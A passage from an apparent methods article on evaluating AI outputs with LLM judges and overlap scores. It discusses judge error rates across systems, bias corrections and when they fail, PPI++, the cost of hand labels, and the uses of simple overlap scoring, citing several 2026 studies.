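As long as the denominator is positive, this can't change which system is ahead; it only widens the gap. Using the average false-positive rate of 0.175 for both A and B would increase B's false lead from 0.04 to 0.055.

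A judge's error rate can differ enormously between the systems it assesses. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared three judges' verdicts on software fixes by 35 coding agents with the results of software tests. One judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, accepted 7.5% of one agent's failed fixes and 95% of another's. All three judges tended to accept failed fixes more often when they came from stronger agents, perhaps because these agents' mistakes look more convincing.

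Li also corrected each new version's score with the previous version's error rates, which raised the average error in the comparison between the two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. In one case, an update to an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its success rate on the tests by 0.4 points, but two of the judges scored the new version 8.0 and 9.6 points higher.

The tests can be wrong, so some of the fixes that failed them may have been good. The judges ranked the 35 agents in much the same order as the tests did, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79. Judges are therefore more useful for telling strong agents from weak ones than for deciding whether a new version is slightly better than the last.

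A more direct check is to label the same cases for both sides of a comparison. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this for an experiment in which two conditions had differed by 0.093 under automatic scoring. When a second rater scored the same cases, the difference was only 0.023, which could have been due to chance. This shows that the finding depended on the scorer, but because the second rater was a language model, it doesn't show which scorer was right.

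### When the correction fails

The correction divides by 1 − n − f, so when this number is close to zero, small errors in the estimated rates become large errors in the result. At exactly zero, the scorer accepts right and wrong outputs equally often, so its score contains no information about accuracy. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rules out this case in its derivation, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes the judge does better than guessing.

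Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example of a weak judge. Mistral Large judged answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen |
|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 |
| Judge's raw scores | −0.127 |
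| Correction with shared error rates | −0.330 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.002 (95% interval from −0.635 to +0.528) |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead. The shared correction made the error much larger, as expected from dividing −0.127 by Qwen's J. Correcting with separate rates removed most of the bias, but the interval is too wide for the estimate to be useful.

Fiedler had more success with a method called PPI++. It starts with the accuracy of the hand-labelled outputs and adjusts it:

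- estimate = accuracy of the labelled sample + λ × (judge's score for all outputs − judge's score for the labelled sample)

If the judge is poor, the weight λ shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies mainly on the hand labels. For the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 0.149, about three times the true value.

With a better scorer, the cost of labels can still make the correction pointless. Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen answers from each of systems A and B to estimate the error rates, and the scorer then assesses an unlimited number of other answers. The 95% margins of error would be roughly:

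| Estimate | Using the scorer and the correction | Using only the 200 hand labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A | ±0.04 | ±0.07 |
| Accuracy of B | ±0.09 | ±0.07 |
| A's lead over B | ±0.10 | ±0.10 |

The scorer helps with A, where it rarely accepts a wrong answer. With B, correcting the scorer's results gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the scorer and counting the right answers among the 200. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' replies. None of the seven judges they tested would have given a more precise result than the hand labels alone. Li found that combining a judge with 80 labelled tasks narrowed the margin of error by only 5%.

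If the labels record whether an output matches the key instead of whether it is true, the correction removes the scorer's errors but not errors in the key. It also does not account for missing facts, because it covers only the outputs that a system produced.

### The case for keeping overlap scores

Developers can still use simple overlap scores. Oliva and colleagues note that these scores are easy to implement and work best when outputs are short or must closely match the reference. They also cite evidence that automatic scores are better at identifying weak systems than at separating average ones from good ones.

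Automatic scoring without a judge can be fast. GROBID's *Benchmaking pmc*, which tests a program that extracts references from scientific papers, took 19 minutes to compute results for an answer key with more than 90,000 references.

The same output and key also always give the same overlap score, whereas judges are less dependable. Li planned to use a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, but a service failure cut off its verdicts after 7,653 of the 8,750 fixes. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, rewording the instructions changed which judges were stricter. The rank correlation between the judges' order of strictness under the two wordings was only 0.56.

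These qualities make overlap scores useful for tracking small changes in one system. If an update leaves the style of the outputs alone, the scorer's error rates should stay about the same, and

- change in observed accuracy = (1 − n − f) × change in true accuracy

With B's error rates, a true gain of five points would appear as a gain of three. The direction is still right, and a developer can run the test after every change.

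An update that makes answers longer could produce the same three-point gain without making them more accurate. If B's true accuracy stayed at 50% while the false-positive rate rose from 0.30 to 0.36, the observed accuracy would rise from 0.60 to 0.63. A developer can usually tell the difference by checking whether the average answer length has changed and reading some of the newly accepted answers.
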